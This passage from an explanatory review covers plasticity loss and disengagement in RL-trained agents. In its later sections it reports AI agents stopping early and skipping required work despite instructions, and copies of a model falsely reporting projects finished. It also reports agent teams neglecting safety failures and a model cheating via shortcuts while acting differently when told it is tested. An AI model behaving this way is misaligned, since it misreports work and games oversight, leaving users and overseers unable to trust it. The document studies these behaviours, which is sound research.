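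Dilution differs from the other mechanisms because the mixture of data may be at fault as much as the network. A network might learn easily from a new attempt if it trained on that attempt alone, but slowly when the attempt is mixed with a larger amount of old data.

### When a policy becomes too exact

Grieco and colleagues found another possible cause in PPO agents that control robots. The network outputs an average action, and a number σ sets how widely the actual actions vary around it. Training tends to shrink σ, much as it lowers entropy in language models. The gradient of an action's log-probability is proportional to 1/σ, so updates get larger as σ shrinks.

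The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the average gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent can become unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that worked early in training may later be too high. To test this, they trained a simulated robot arm and restored σ to its starting value every 500 iterations. The gradient and curvature changed with σ roughly as predicted.

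They then repeated the ant experiment in the version where the floor's friction changes every two million steps, running each method 100 times. Ordinary PPO's performance collapsed as σ did. The remedies that had prevented the collapse for Dohare and colleagues also kept σ higher. One of these was an L2 penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero. When Grieco and colleagues left out the penalty but made σ follow the same course as it had with the penalty, ordinary PPO did about as well as PPO with the penalty.

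In a further test, the researchers lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The smaller updates prevented the collapse but did not restore the network's ability to adapt to a new floor. Reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why many remedies work. Their evidence is good for this benchmark, but σ can't explain the results on images, because those networks had no policy and therefore no σ.

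They also tested adaptation on a real robot arm. After training the arm in simulation to reach targets, they locked its base joint and continued training. When they first restored σ to its starting value, the arm solved the altered task in simulation within 100 iterations. On the real arm, this policy scored an average of 0.045 over 50 targets, against −0.009 for the best alternative, although they tested only one trained policy per method. A larger σ also makes the arm try more varied movements, so it may have learned faster because it had better examples to learn from rather than because its network was more plastic.

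### Noise and runaway estimates

Real sensors are noisy, and noise can speed up or slow down a network's loss of plasticity, its ability to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated bodies, varying the sensor noise. On the four-legged running task, noisier sensors left more networks with low plasticity, and most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all of it. On an easier two-legged running task, sensor noise left the networks more plastic on average. The researchers suggest that a little noise kept the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

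Plasticity fell most early in training. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew with sensor noise. This fits the idea that agents overfit to their first, unreliable experiences.

On the four-legged task with the noisiest sensors, runaway estimates of future reward did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity. SAC trains each estimate towards

reward now + γ × its own estimate for the next situation

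If the network overestimates the value of the next situation, it trains its current estimate towards a target that is too high, and the errors can compound. In these runs, training never recovered. Such extreme targets can also destroy plasticity, so a low score on a plasticity test isn't enough to show which problem came first. On the humanoid task, the estimates didn't grow out of control, and the remedies made less difference.

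### Very long runs with several agents

Long training need not end in collapse. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to cook and deliver soup together in a series of simulated kitchens. The agents went through the same ten kitchens up to ten times, training for 100 million steps in each kitchen each time. The longest runs took about ten billion steps, 200 times as many as the ant took.

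The researchers compared how well the agents learned on each repetition with how well they had learned the first time. Their loss of learning ability, measured from zero on the first pass, was 0.17 after three repetitions and 0.20 after ten, so most of the decline came early. The share of dormant units rose from 41% to 51%. The agents had lost some plasticity, but less than earlier studies had found in much shorter training.

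Tomilin and colleagues suspect that separate output layers for each kitchen protected the rest of the network from conflicting updates, but they didn't test whether this preserved plasticity. Returning to the same kitchens may also have helped the agents, since the picture classifier was always trained on new pairs.

The same work shows that protecting old skills can make a network less able to learn new ones. One standard method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and the penalties add up. Over ten kitchens, agents trained this way scored 1.60, where 1 is the best a single cook could do. Over 100 kitchens, they scored only 0.23, while a version that gradually relaxed the old penalties still scored 1.45.

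### Remedies and their costs

All the successful remedies change the training procedure rather than just continuing the original run. A network that has lost plasticity may still improve slowly if that run continues.

Full resets are the simplest option, but the agent performs badly until it has relearned the task. That may be acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real robot. Resets also require a replay buffer and enough updates to relearn from it. In *AltNet*'s experiments with only one update per step, the performance of agents with standard resets collapsed almost immediately after each reset.

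*AltNet* avoids the drop by training two networks that share a replay buffer. One acts while the other learns from the recorded experience. At fixed intervals, the method resets the acting network and switches control to the other, so a newly reset network never controls the robot. Across four simulated tasks and two update rates, its average performance during training was about 38% higher than SAC's and 12% higher than with standard resets. The method has to update two networks instead of one, but two smaller networks with the same total number of weights as one SAC network did almost as well as two full-sized ones.

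Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues developed, replaces a few units at a time. It keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, calculated as

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

At intervals, the method gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network has already learned. The new unit is exempt from replacement for a set number of updates, since it would otherwise look useless and be replaced immediately. In the object-recognition experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

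With continual backpropagation, the picture classifier kept its plasticity for thousands of tasks, and the ant on the unchanging floor continued to improve throughout training. The ant also needed a small L2 penalty, because without one its performance depended heavily on the exact settings. The penalty alone also reduced the collapse, but it made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour. Grieco and colleagues' repeat of the experiment casts some doubt on the method's advantage. When they switched off the randomness in the final policies, the ants trained with continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than those trained with the penalty alone.

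The evidence on normalization is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that it made the loss of plasticity worse, as did Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that normalizing each layer's outputs helped SAC on harder tasks, mainly by stopping the runaway estimates. But adding normalization to resets gave worse results than resets alone at every level of sensor noise they tried, so two remedies don't necessarily work better together.

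Lyle and colleagues combine normalization with direct control of the effective learning rate. After an update, they rescale each layer's weights to their original size, so growing weights can no longer slow learning. They then periodically raise the learning rate so that the network can overwrite old features, and lower it again so that training can converge. In one test, an image classifier trained this way, first on part of its data and then on all of it, ended up as accurate as one that had all the data from the start.

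In reinforcement learning, the higher rates sometimes made training unstable. Atari agents that frequently updated their networks did best when the researchers raised and lowered the rate repeatedly during the first 40 million frames of play and then kept it low. Agents that updated less often gained about as much from lowering the rate once, so for them the benefit probably didn't come from restoring plasticity late in training.

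### Do language models lose plasticity?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) reports a test on language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert words into numbers. The models learned to predict text in eight languages, one at a time, with five billion tokens of each. The researchers repeated this cycle up to 48 times, always with newly sampled text.

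After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese would still be new to the model the next time. They restarted the optimizer for every language, so its stored statistics could not have caused any decline.

Training on other languages at first made most of the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. In the 314-million-parameter model, the total error over Vietnamese training fell by more than 1.5%. But every model eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model from the seventh. The changes were at most a few percent, much smaller than the ant's complete collapse.

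The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline began:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of five-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model ten times larger can train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts that the loss starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and nine trillion for a seven-billion-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work that fits these predictions, in which one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent effect at two trillion. Predictions for current leading models are very uncertain, because those models are far larger than any tested and some of the tested models lay well off the fitted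 line.

Switching between languages wasn't necessary for the loss. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, though the largest declined more slowly.

No internal measure tracked the decline in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for twelve cycles after the decline began.

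Training on text resembles reinforcement learning in that the network has to keep learning as its data change. But text gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token, whereas an agent may get one score for a whole attempt. An agent that gets worse also collects worse data, while the text stays the same however the model behaves. On the other hand, GRPO doesn't train a network to estimate future reward, so it can't produce the runaway estimates seen in SAC.

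The length of training differs too. One cycle through the eight languages took about 76,000 updates, while NVIDIA's long reinforcement learning run, which kept improving a language model, took about 3,000 steps. The language study is therefore better evidence on whether long pretraining leaves a model less able to learn from later reinforcement learning than on whether reinforcement learning itself causes the loss.

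If pretraining does have this effect, a full reset would be impractical because it would erase everything the model had learned. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest reinitializing only little-used parts of the network or limiting the growth of its weights, but they didn't test either. They cite other work in which a stronger pull towards small weights made language models more plastic but worse at predicting text at the end of pretraining.

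## Withdrawal from tools and teammates while scores rise

An agent can withdraw from part of its work while its network is still learning and its score is improving. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about photographs, and it almost stopped using its only tool while its accuracy rose. A rising score makes such a withdrawal easy to miss and makes it less clear whether anything has gone wrong.

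### A visual agent that stopped zooming in

The agent, Mini-o3, had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image. To zoom, it writes the coordinates of a box, and the software returns that part of the image. Kim and colleagues trained it further with a variant of GRPO on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional scenes, such as which of two objects a man is facing. They rewarded only correct final answers.

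Accuracy on a benchmark of 5,250 questions rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. By step 80, the share of rollouts with at least one zoom had fallen from about 20% to about 2%. In a repeat of the experiment with 6,000 different training questions, this share fell from about 40% to nearly zero.

The reward had no per-step penalty that could explain this. The researchers had also addressed two less obvious penalties on long attempts. They excluded rollouts that ran out of turns from the update instead of counting them as failures, and they used a version of the update with less bias towards short answers. They suspect that training still favours direct answers because a zoom makes the attempt longer and more complicated, but they don't claim to have proved it.

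Policy-gradient training can teach an agent to stop using a tool even when the reward doesn't penalize its use. Suppose that, early in training, rollouts with a zoom are right 50% of the time and rollouts without one are right 55% of the time. Zooming then has a negative average advantage, so training makes it rarer. With eight rollouts per question, a zoom rate of 20% puts at least one zoom in 83% of groups, but a rate of 2% puts one in only 15%. If better reasoning later makes zooming worthwhile, the agent will have few zoom rollouts to learn that from.

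Kim and colleagues then varied the training to see what the tool had contributed.

| Training | Rollouts with a zoom at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Zooming banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used a zoom | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, zooming banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The agent that stopped zooming did slightly better than one that had never been able to zoom. Kim and colleagues conclude that early zooming helped the agent learn to answer without it.

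The bonus made the agent zoom in every rollout but hardly improved its accuracy. At step 40 it zoomed about three times as often as the ordinary agent, but it was mostly looking at the same places more often. Its boxes for a given question had an average overlap of 0.557, compared with 0.554 for the ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 means identical boxes.

The entropy term rewarded variety whenever the policy's entropy fell below a target. The overlap dropped to 0.494 and accuracy rose to 62.9%, although the policy still gradually stopped zooming. Applying the term for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5% accuracy. The term didn't help when zooming was banned, so the gain depended on having the tool during training.

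The 62.9% is the best score the agent reached at any point in training, so it somewhat overstates the agent's performance. The paper mentions no repeat runs, so the 1.1-point difference between the ordinary agent and the one that could never zoom might be chance. The gap of about five points between the two entropy runs is better evidence that access to the tool helped. The training methods ranked the same way for a second agent, which answered questions about medical images with a wider set of tools. It scored 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

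### Disengagement or economy?

The visual agent withdrew from the zoom tool but still answered every question. Its training reward rose, and a user who pays for computing time might welcome the shorter answers. The withdrawal is wasteful only if zooming would still have corrected some of the agent's mistakes.

A rising average can't rule that out. Suppose one question in ten needs a zoom, and the agent gets 90% of those right with a zoom and 40% without. At first it zooms on every question that needs it and gets half of the other questions right, for an overall score of 54%. Training then removes the zooms but raises accuracy on the other questions to 60%. The overall score rises to 58%, even though accuracy on the questions that need a zoom falls from 90% to 40%.

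To tell the two apart, a researcher could have the finished agent answer each question twice, once with a forced zoom and once with zooming disabled. If zooming didn't improve accuracy on any identifiable group of questions, the agent had dropped an unnecessary step. If zooming helped with small objects, for example, and the agent no longer chose to zoom in on them, it had disengaged. The agent might also have forgotten how to place a useful zoom box, so the test should include boxes chosen by an earlier version of the agent.

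Kim and colleagues' experiments changed what the agent could do during training, so they don't directly measure how much zooming would help the finished agent. Their results on a second benchmark, of 1,200 questions about depth and distance, suggest that it can do without most zooms. The starting model scored 77.6%. The agent trained to zoom every time fell to 74.5%, while the one trained with the entropy term, which rarely zoomed, rose to 78.8%. But an agent that has stopped zooming could do much worse on tasks that require finding tiny objects in large pictures.

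### When dropping the tool costs accuracy

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies small language models that solve mathematics problems with the help of a program that runs code. Under an existing training method called ReTool, Qwen2.5-1.5B increasingly answered without running code while its accuracy on the training problems rose. Under the paper's own method, TACA, the model continued to use code. The TACA model averaged 33.24% on six held-out benchmarks, compared with 28.59% for the ReTool model, which makes giving up the tool look less like a gain in efficiency.

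The same model trained without any tool averaged 28.33%, so the agent that drifted away from code did about as well as if it had never had it. It could have done better, and by the designers' goal its withdrawal was a waste. TACA changes several parts of training, so continued tool use may not explain the whole gain, but 87% of the correct rollouts during TACA training used code, so the tool probably contributed much of it.

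Code may have mattered more than zooming because it gives exact results for calculations that a small model often gets wrong, while zooming enlarges part of a picture the agent can already see.

The paper also explains how training can discourage useful tool calls. The method it analyses, a form of GRPO for tasks with several turns, gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout runs its code correctly and then makes a mistake in the final reasoning, training makes the code call less likely too. Successful rollouts don't necessarily make up for this. Suppose a group has four rollouts of three turns each, and three of them end in the right answer. The right ones have an advantage of +0.577 and the wrong one −1.732. Each right rollout contains 20 tokens of tool calls, while the wrong one contains 100 because it tried again after an error. The total credit for tool calls is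 then

3 × 20 × 0.577 − 100 × 1.732 ≈ −139

The update discourages tool calls overall, even though most of the group succeeded. With turn-level averaging of rewards, this happens whenever wrong rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones. Models tend to retry failed calls, and retries are more common in wrong rollouts, so training also penalizes attempts to recover from errors. Counting every token equally makes this worse because it gives long wrong rollouts more weight. This weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

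Tool use can get worse without becoming less frequent, so a trainer who monitors only the number of calls can miss the problem. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with this method, kept using tools at a roughly steady rate, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a baseline without tools.

TACA makes three changes. When the tool-call tokens for a question have a negative average advantage, it raises all their advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. It compares the rewards of attempts with and without the tool on the same question, and favours whichever did better. It also keeps training the model to imitate tool calls from earlier successful rollouts. Removing any one of these changes lowered the average score by about three percentage points. In this case, the same reward for right answers could sustain tool use once the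 trainers changed how they distributed credit.

### A collapse into empty tool calls

Training can also make a model stop using tools while its score falls. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks that required several tool calls and answers to follow-up requests. Under plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average test score fell from 3.5% to zero, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

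In the late stages, Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly produced a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a formatting fault, because training had made a few control markers so likely that they appeared in the wrong places and broke the structure of the calls. To an observer, the output might look as if the model had given up.

To check whether the model had lost the underlying ability, it was tested on another benchmark in two formats. In the format used for training, it scored zero, down from 31.6% before training. In an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.75%, down from 26%. Most of its ability to make simple calls had therefore survived. The test can't show whether its ability to handle longer tasks also survived, because in the unfamiliar format the model scored zero on tasks with several turns even before training.

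Imitation training before GRPO prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which then reached 17.25%, but Qwen3-1.7B still fell to zero. Alternating between imitation and GRPO worked for both models, raising average scores to 20% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.25% for Qwen3-1.7B. In this method, whenever every attempt at a task failed, the model imitated a correct solution before returning to GRPO. However, the method also lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score in the unfamiliar format to 8.75%, far below that of the untrained model.

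### Agents that use tools too often

Other agents learn to call tools whether they need them or not. Chen and colleagues, who developed the penalty on tool calls that varies with a question's difficulty, call this tool abuse. They found that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.70 calls per question on five sets of mathematics problems when it was only prompted to use tools, and 0.96 after training with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose from 0.62 to 1.13.

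The trained 7B model called tools more often on easy problems than on hard ones. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it made 1.08 calls per question and got 90.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the starting model without tools. On the 2025 AIME, where the starting model had solved only 10% of the problems, the trained model made 0.83 calls per question.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of comparisons. Most training methods produced very few rollouts without a tool call, so the trainer had almost no evidence that the model could have managed without one. Their method adds tool-free rollouts, which help show whether a tool is needed, much like disabling the zoom in a test of the visual agent.

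Models rewarded for correct answers can therefore use tools too much as well as too little. Their behavior at the start of training may explain part of the difference. The visual agent answered without zooming in most rollouts from the start, so training had many direct answers to strengthen. Chen and colleagues' models seldom answered without a tool, so there were few direct answers to strengthen.

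### Lazy agents

An agent in a team can leave the work to a partner, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. It can arise when the whole team shares one reward. Suppose two warehouse robots share a reward of 1 for every parcel that arrives. The first robot delivers 90% of the parcels on its own. The second is still clumsy, and whenever it moves it gets in the way and cuts the success rate to 80%. If the second robot moves half the time, the average reward is 0.85, so moving has an advantage of −0.05 and standing still has an advantage of +0.05. The second robot learns to stand still, and the team's score rises to 0.90. But the robot never gets the practice that might have let the pair carry twice as many parcels.

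The problem is older than language-model agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 work by Sunehag and colleagues on dividing a team's reward into individual contributions. Most earlier studies dealt with agents that act at the same time. Zhang and colleagues expected less laziness among agents that take turns, because a useless turn makes the next agent's task harder.

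One study examined ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the work while a second carries out the reasoning. Both use the same network with different instructions. The trainer scores only the final answer and gives every turn the same credit.

The reasoning agent often sent blank replies or copied the planner. In one case, the question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation, but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

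The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the network's attention to one message and using KL divergence to record how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. In one training run they tracked, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after ordinary training. Instructions that forbade empty or trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The researchers' full method reached 78.4%, solving 20 more problems than ordinary training. The drop after ordinary training was three problems and the gain from the instructions was six, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

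Average scores over seven benchmarks suggest that the laziness hurt performance. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent trained with GRPO scored 55.1%, the ordinary pair 52.0% and the pair trained with the full method 58.4%. The better-trained pair beat the single agent, so leaving the work to one agent gave up a possible improvement. More of the ordinary training didn't help, since the ordinary pair's reward fell to zero after 150 steps.

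Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a confidently stated mistake can influence the next message as much as a good idea. Researchers can use it to identify a partner that does nothing, but not to tell whether an active one is useful.

### Why short exchanges can gain an advantage

Zhang and colleagues blame part of the problem on a detail of the training method. To prevent attempts with many turns from dominating the update, ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns, T:

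push on each turn = advantage / T

If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of 1, each turn gets a reinforcement of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. Each turn in the short attempt is therefore reinforced three times as strongly. During the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns on average than other attempts.

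This explanation is incomplete, because the same rule applies to failures. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failure receives a smaller penalty than a long one, but their formula gives each turn of a two-turn failure three times the penalty. If short and long attempts each succeed half the time, the pushes from successes and failures cancel out for both, so dividing by T favors neither.

The division does favour a lazy reply if the exchange tends to be short when it succeeds and long when it fails. Suppose that after a blank reply, the planner either gets the answer in two turns or struggles on for six and fails, each half the time. With advantages of +1 and −1, the average push on the blank reply is

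½ × 1/2 − ½ × 1/6 = 1/6

Training then reinforces blank replies, even though they lead to success no more often than useful replies that always result in six-turn exchanges. The published comparison gives only the average number of turns with and without lazy behaviour, so it is unclear whether ReMA's exchanges followed this pattern.

Removing the division by T helped but wasn't enough. The full method also rewards steps that influence what follows and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7B pair scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% with the division kept, and 45.3% with the division removed but no influence reward. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern. These test scores are only indirect evidence of how much laziness each change removed.

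### Temporary rewards for teamwork

Rewarding teamwork can create the opposite problem, pointless activity. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey by a different Zhang, describes coordinating agents that earn a bonus for delegating and so start helpers that have nothing useful to do. It also describes agents that earn a bonus for successful tool calls and so make redundant ones.

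The survey's main example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot that can coordinate up to 100 helpers. Its reward in training was

task result + λ₁ × (bonus for working in parallel) + λ₂ × (bonus for helpers that finish)

The second bonus makes it harder for the coordinator to earn the first by starting helpers that never complete anything. Moonshot reports reducing the weights on both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training. According to Zhang's survey, the bonuses get the coordinator to try delegating before it has learned to delegate well, and removing them stops it from delegating just to collect them.

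The visual agent's results are consistent with this approach. A permanent bonus made the agent zoom every time for little gain, while using the entropy term to encourage exploration for just 60 steps gave almost its full benefit. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail to show how much its bonuses contributed, or whether the coordinator would delegate less if training continued long after they were removed.

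### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also neglect a problem even when each member does the assigned work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term associated with studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of language models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose a compromise.

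The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

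The gap might reflect a different choice between safety and cost, since a team that misses more cases also spends less. But Srinivasan and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that neglect accounts for a substantial part of it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system for dangerous failures, and when they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

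Group chats and ordinary reviews of teammates' work didn't reliably help. On the sepsis task, the most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file. With both changes, teams were about as safe as single agents.

These experiments show how models behave in teams, but not that training caused the behaviour. The researchers used already trained models and did not train them further. The same model acted more responsibly when it worked alone, and new roles and instructions restored that behaviour without changing the model's weights. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, which could encourage them to stay within their assigned part of the job. To test that, researchers would have to put versions of a model from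 before and after such training in the same team and see whether the gap between how responsibly it acts alone and in a team grows.

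## Early stopping in deployed language-model agents

Users of commercial agents also complain that the agents withdraw from work, but these users see only the finished model, not its training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave long tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reported in 2026 that the models often stopped early, skipped large parts of a task despite strong instructions not to, and gave reasons for stopping that made little sense.

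In some cases, Greenblatt told a model exactly when it could stop, and the model checked the criteria, found that it hadn't met them, and stopped anyway. This happened after a stretch with little progress, although the model would have got further if it had continued. He saw early stopping most often on large, difficult tasks that he hadn't broken into smaller pieces. It seemed more common when the instructions were vague, but it also happened when the model only had to improve a score it could easily check.

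These stops were wasteful given the goal Greenblatt had set. He could mostly work around them by changing the instructions and the harness, but the problem sometimes came back in another part of the system.

Greenblatt is an informed observer, but he didn't run a controlled test. He doesn't say how many runs he observed, and he couldn't retrain the models to find out which part of their training was responsible. His five explanations are hypotheses, but they predict stops at different points in a task, so his observations fit some better than others.

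### Five possible causes

The first cause of early stopping that Greenblatt suspects is a training penalty for length, time or cost. Like any per-step penalty, it does no harm if it matches what the user thinks further work is worth. He suspects it doesn't match on long tasks, because training on shorter tasks costs less and late progress is often hard to measure, while the penalty always applies in full.

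Suppose another hour of work improves a program by an amount worth 0.04 to the user. If the grader detects only a quarter of the improvement and the penalty for the hour is 0.02, continuing changes the training reward by 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. The agent therefore scores higher by stopping, even though the user would benefit from the extra hour of work.

This doesn't explain why a model would ignore a direct instruction to continue. Greenblatt thinks the penalty has produced a tendency strong enough to override instructions. He has seen similar behaviour when he tells Opus 4.6 to answer a maths problem immediately, without reasoning. It obeys if the problem is easy, but often reasons anyway if the problem is hard. In training, a right answer that broke the instructions presumably scored better than a wrong one that followed them. The reward in that case favoured more work, so a model can learn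 to override instructions in order to do more work as well as less.

The second explanation concerns the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. When a long task fills the window, some harnesses replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction, and others end the run. A model trained in a harness that ends the run would learn to wrap up before it ran out of space. It might then wrap up early in a harness with compaction too.

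Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window. Greenblatt hasn't seen this much in Opus 4.6 with a million-token window, but that model often stopped long before the window was full. He suggests that it may have carried the habit over from training with shorter windows. That is possible, but the idea that the context limit causes early stopping then becomes harder to test, because a stop at almost any point would fit it. A researcher could give one model the same task with several window sizes and see whether the stopping point moves.

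Stopping before compaction might be sensible if compaction damages the work badly enough. Greenblatt accepts this, but he would want the model to give that reason instead of saying the work is done.

The third explanation is that occasional mistakes can cut many long tasks short, even if the agent has no tendency to stop. The agent reaches many points where it could declare the work finished, and a single wrong decision to stop ends the run. A wrong decision to continue only wastes some time and is easy to overlook. If the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each point, it will cut short about 18% of tasks with 20 such points and about 87% of tasks with 200.

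Greenblatt doubts that this explains most of what he saw. He had told the models very explicitly to be thorough, and he never saw one that was unreasonably thorough, though random errors in both directions should sometimes produce one. The timing of the stops is also evidence against it. Random errors would be spread evenly over the decision points, but many of the stops he describes came after progress had stalled or, with Opus 4.5, when the context window was nearly full.

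Fourth, a mistaken report of completion can spread when several copies of a model share a project. One copy exaggerates what it has done, or writes that the whole project is finished when it has finished only its own part. Other copies read this and treat it as true, sometimes despite contrary evidence. Greenblatt wonders why the opposite idea, that much more work remains, doesn't spread as easily.

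The hot stove effect may explain part of this. A copy that reads "more work remains" does some work and finds out whether that was true, but a copy that reads "finished" stops and learns nothing more. The effect can't be the whole explanation, because some copies saw contrary evidence and ignored it.

The fifth explanation is that training against endless loops has taught models to quit whenever they seem to be stuck. This fits well with agents stopping after progress stalls. A long search for small improvements produces many similar results in a row, which an agent trained to avoid repetition could mistake for a loop.

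### Objections from other users

People who replied to Greenblatt proposed causes he had not listed. One thought much of the behaviour comes from pretraining, because the stories and documents a model learns to imitate come to an end. Another pointed out that all training material has to fit in the context window and that short examples probably far outnumber long ones, so a very long task is unfamiliar to the model. If either is right, early stopping should already appear in models that have had no reinforcement learning. A developer could check this by running versions of a model from before that stage in the same harness.

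A third reply passed on a claim that many training tasks check only part of what they ask the model to do. This is hearsay, but it would explain why agents skip parts of tasks better than a length penalty alone. Suppose a task has ten parts and the grader checks six. An agent that skips the other four loses no reward, and gains some if there is also a length penalty. Training can't correct the omission because the grader doesn't check those parts.

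One commenter argued that developers shouldn't rush to train the tendency away because, all else being equal, an AI system that gets tired is less dangerous than one that doesn't. Greenblatt replied that he doesn't think the tendency makes current systems safer. He thinks it probably does slight harm by making them less useful for work that is hard to check, and that it is a sign that their training rewards the wrong things.

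Another commenter had seen the same models act without being asked, so the models may not have a general tendency to stop.

### A comparison with and without a shortcut

Better controlled evidence comes from Goodhart Labs, which tests whether agents cheat. *Fable 5.2 Tries Less on Some Hard Tasks When a Shortcut is Available* (November 2026) compared runs of Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, with and without a shortcut in the environment, meaning a way to score well without doing the work as intended. With a shortcut, 12 of 17 runs stopped within three minutes, compared with 6 of 19 without one. The mean working time was 3.9 minutes with a shortcut and 12.3 minutes without.

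If the shortcut made no difference, a gap at least as large as 12 of 17 against 6 of 19 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. As the title indicates, the effect didn't appear on every hard task, which makes a chance result more of a concern. Across five tasks with no real effect, the chance of at least one gap this unlikely would be about 20%. The difference in working time is large, but the finding needs more runs to confirm it.

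The early stops might be cases of cheating, since a run that uses the shortcut will be short. Other results from the same group make that less likely. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in almost no runs in most of the group's test environments and in about 10% of runs overall. At the overall rate, cheating would account for about two of the 17 runs. But two environments had far more cheating than the rest, so this estimate would be too low for a task like those.

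An agent might also notice a shortcut, decline to use it and hand the task back with a warning, which a user could welcome. A researcher would have to read what the agent reported when it stopped to tell this apart from disengagement.

The model's behaviour also depends on whether it is told that it is being tested. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Even without such a line, the model might infer from a suspiciously easy shortcut that it is being tested. The short runs may therefore be a poor guide to how long it works for an ordinary user.

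Fable 5.2 can work for longer than three minutes. It averaged 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of nine test suites, and produced almost four times as much text as the median competing system (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A fixed limit on effort can't explain both results. Greenblatt's explanations can't account for the shortcut effect on their own either, since the model had the same training in both conditions. Something about the shortcut must have changed the model's behavior.

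### Early stopping in Claude Opus 4.8

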